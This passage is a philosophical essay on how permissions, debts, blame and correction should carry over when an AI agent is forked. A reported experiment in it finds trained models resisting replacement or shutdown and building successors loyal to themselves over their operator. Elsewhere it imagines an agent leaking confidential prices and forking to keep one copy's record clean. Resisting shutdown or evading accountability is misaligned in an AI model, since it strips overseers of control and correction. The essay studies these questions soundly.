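Suppose A and B are perfect copies, but only A may place orders. If permissions followed identity or character, this would make no sense, because the firm has as much reason to trust B as A. As a convention it is reasonable, since one buyer is enough and two might order the same paper twice. But the firm does need a practical reason like this. P's carelessness that morning would not justify stopping only B from ordering, because it would be an equally good reason to stop A.

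In the second case, the firm builds B from a summary that leaves out P's promise of 30 units to the supplier, so B has no memory of it. On Locke's view, B didn't make the promise. Blaming B for not paying would be unfair and probably useless, but the supplier never agreed that a faulty summary could cancel its claim, so the debt should survive. The firm is at fault if it assigned B the payment without mentioning the debt, and adding a line about it to B's instructions would do more good than any penalty.

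Both positions have more trouble when a firm forks an agent to shed a debt. Suppose the firm imitates the Texas two-step by moving the money to A and leaving the promise with B. A theory based on psychological continuity handles this fairly well, since A remembers the promise and so inherits it too. But the firm could avoid this by replacing P with a new agent that runs on another model and has none of P's memories. If the rules follow identity, the supplier then has no claim on the new agent, even if it holds all of P's money.

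A convention can close this gap by attaching the debt to the firm or to the money. A careless convention can also create the gap, as in the successor rule that Gurney and Morstatter simulated, where a copy inherits its source's commitment but not its balance. They list as an open question which liability rules would make a duty shared by a whole lineage change how agents behave. Leibo and colleagues suggest having registrars check an agent's lineage and letting a sanctioned operator create new agents only on probation. This works only if operators can't hide the lineage, whereas a debt that belongs to the firm can be assigned without tracing the lineage at all.

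In the last case, P has decided to send one supplier's confidential prices to a rival at 12:01 in return for a discount. The firm doesn't know this and forks P at noon. A sends the prices. B would have sent them too, but the firm has given it an inbox to sort.

A rule that blames only the agent named in the log would leave B alone. Leibo and colleagues describe a registration system like this, in which similar agents that didn't cause the harm can carry on as normal. B would then keep its access to the prices and its plan to leak them. Worse, any agent planning something wrong could fork first, let one copy act and keep the other's record clean.

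Here the identity position has the better argument. B inherited the plan, and the firm should suspend B's access until somebody has dealt with it. Whether B also deserves punishment is less clear. We usually blame people less for a wrong they planned than for one they committed, and B might have changed its mind at the last second. The law of conspiracy doesn't fit well either, because it requires an agreement, and A and B only inherited a decision that P made alone. If the fork had happened a month earlier and A had formed the plan since then, B would have had no part in it.

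### A different relation for each inheritance

These results suggest a mixed view in which permissions follow what the firm granted, debts follow the debtor and its assets, and blame and correction follow the plans and habits that led to the harm. Shoemaker similarly suggests that different practical concerns depend on different relations.

A critic could say that this only lists the rules. If we may pick a new relation whenever an answer looks wrong, we can fit any set of answers without explaining them.

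The mixed view does better if we choose the relation for each rule according to that rule's purpose. A budget is meant to limit the firm's total spending, so it can't follow similarity, because every copy of an agent would then raise the limit. A debt protects a creditor, so it must follow a relation the debtor can't change alone. Correction is meant to prevent a repeat, so it must reach every agent with the fault, and copying an agent copies the fault.

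This also helps with reputation, which predicts how an agent will behave and gives it something to lose. Letting every fork inherit a good reputation in full serves the first purpose but not the second, which explains why suppliers find it hard to decide what a fork should get.

A rule's purpose doesn't always settle how the rule should apply to forks. If punishment is meant to deter, we can ask which agents it would deter. But if it is meant to give wrongdoers what they deserve, that purpose doesn't determine whether two forks together deserve one punishment or two, so somebody must still choose.

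A more practical objection is that rights and duties often go together for good reason. A fork that has to pay 30 units needs the money, permission to spend it and a record of the promise. If the firm allocates each of these by a separate rule, it may create a fork that owes money but can't pay. A firm that adopts the mixed view should therefore check that each fork can carry out its duties.

### If identity is itself a convention

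The argument so far has treated identity as a fact and convention as a choice. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller (2004), in *How to be a Conventional Person*, deny that we can separate the two. They compare persons to nations. A nation consists of land, people and certain conventions, and without the conventions only the land and the people would be left. Similarly, they think a person consists of a conscious being and practices such as caring about one's own future, taking blame for one's past and owning property. They allow that a robot could be a person in this sense if it were conscious and had these practices.

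People usually don't notice these conventions because they are settled. We all expect to survive a night's sleep, for example. Teleportation is puzzling because our practices developed in a world where mind and body stay together, so they don't cover cases where the two separate. Forking an agent would presumably be another unsettled case. If so, people haven't yet decided how to treat forks, and there is no hidden fact about whether P is A or B for the firm to discover.

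Merricks (2001), in *Realism about Personal Identity Over Time*, thinks this makes survival depend on the wrong things, and asks "who among us honestly fears death by paradigm shift?" Braddon-Mitchell and Miller reply that a decree doesn't by itself change the practices that matter. Brown-haired people would still plan their lives and care about their futures if a law declared that they weren't persons. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller also distinguish convention from "mere convention", such as which side of the road to drive on, where any choice will do as long as everybody makes the same one. We care deeply about the practices that make us persons, and some of them may be built into our brains.

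That reply works less well for AI agents. Human self-concern is hard to change, but a developer can change what an agent treats as itself with some extra training, or perhaps a sentence in its instructions. An ordinary software update might therefore be something like death by paradigm shift for P.

It also matters whose conventions count. *Conventionalist Accounts of Personal Identity Over Time*, a survey of these views, distinguishes private from public versions. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller, in *Conativism about Personal Identity*, prefer a private one, on which a person's own desires help settle which future person they will be. If Martha expects to survive teleportation and Phyllida doesn't, both can be right about themselves. Kovacs, in *Diachronic Self-making*, defends the weaker view that our conventions don't affect how long anything lasts, but what we think about ourselves determines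 what "I" refers to.

Neither view gives the supplier a usable rule. If P's own attitudes determined who its successors were, P might escape its promise by ceasing to care about either fork. A creditor needs a public rule that the debtor can't change. So even if identity is conventional, the conventions that decide who pays may differ from those that make somebody a person.

### Which part of an AI is the agent?

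It is also hard to decide what P was in the first place. Pando, a grove of aspens in Utah, has around 47,000 genetically identical trunks growing from one root system. Someone cutting firewood can count trunks, while a biologist may count one organism. An AI system offers at least as many choices. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) lists several that the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes, including the model, the hardware running it, the "thread" of a single conversation and a "virtual instance" that can persist across conversations. Chalmers thinks that when only one model is involved, users are talking to a virtual instance.

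A and B are the same agent, along with every other customer's copy, if the agent is the model, but they have been two agents since noon if it is the conversation. One could also count the persona that both forks share, or the group they form when they work together. The best choice depends partly on why the firm is counting. To divide a budget, it should count every process that can spend. If it wants B to check A's orders, the shared model and history matter more, because B may overlook the same mistakes as A or be too ready to cooperate with it.

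Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, tested what happens when a developer makes this choice for the model. They trained five open-weight models to use "I" for one of five things: their weights, the running process (the "instance"), the model family, their goal or their preferences. Each version learned from 1,200 short questions and answers about what it was and what would end it. The researchers removed anything that expressed a wish or a value. They then gave the models scenarios with fixed choices, such as a proposal to shut one down and hand its work to an identical copy. The table shows averages over the five models.

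| What "I" refers to | Says an identical copy is itself | Accepts replacement by an identical copy | Accepts replacement by an unrelated model | Approves a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | Under 1% | 47% | 58% | 15% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% | 53% |
| Family | 39% | 74% | 28% | 42% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% | 43% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% | 45% |
| Instance | 0% | 11% | 5% | 24% |

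The answers about identical copies aren't surprising, since most versions had learned in training what counted as themselves. (Many of the "family" version's negative answers said both copies were parts of one self.) The answers about accepting replacement and wanting copies are more informative because the training included nothing about either.

If real agents behave similarly, the same sanction could affect two agents very differently. Shutting down one fork would matter little to an agent that identified with its goal, as long as another fork kept pursuing that goal. An agent that identified with its running process might resist being shut down, even if the firm kept a perfect copy.

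A developer might therefore want to train agents to identify with something that copies share, so that they accept shutdown more easily. But the versions trained this way were also the keenest on being copied. When building a more capable successor for an operator, those that identified with their family, goal or preferences set it up to follow the operator in only 41% to 46% of responses, compared with 96% for the untrained models, and more often made it a continuation of themselves.

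The experiment measured stated choices in invented situations, and no model could actually copy itself or resist anything. Hao and Ho also trained each version only once. Still, the results weaken both positions in their pure forms. What an agent treats as itself was partly a developer's choice, so it can't be a neutral basis for the rules. But once the developer has chosen, a court or a firm can't change what the agent treats as itself by adopting a different convention.

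### If forks had moral status

So far, we have treated the rules as protection for people and companies. Some philosophers think AI systems could one day matter for their own sake. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that a system could be a person without feeling anything, if it had a sense of justice and could form and pursue its own idea of a good life. They don't think any current system qualifies.

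Others object that AI can't have this status. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) lists several versions of the objection, including that AI would lack personhood because it can be duplicated. That seems a weak reason, since if a human divided into Lefty and Righty, both would presumably matter. A stronger objection is that an AI agent may have no experiences or interests at all. In that case, giving forks their own claims would only take money and attention from people who can be harmed, and an operator could create a thousand claimants in a minute.

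If forks did have moral status, the firm couldn't discard B at five o'clock simply because A was still running. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) raises the question of what it would mean morally to turn off such a system or run several copies of it, and doesn't treat the answer as obvious. Merging A and B might require the consent of both. It would still be easy to justify suspending B over the leaked prices, but not deleting it for a plan it never carried out.

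Forks could also have a complaint about starting life in debt. Human heirs generally don't have to pay a dead parent's debts out of their own earnings. By analogy, perhaps B's share of P's debts shouldn't exceed what B received from P, and the firm should cover the rest.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that artificial persons shouldn't simply get the same rights as humans, because they could split into any number of duplicates, merge again or restore an earlier version. If every fork got a vote, an agent could win an election by copying itself. They also doubt that something lasting only a few minutes could be a person, even if it could feel. Many short-lived forks might therefore not count as persons.

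The budget rule would hardly change even if A and B were both persons, because P would still have left them 60 units to share and the supplier would still be owed 30.
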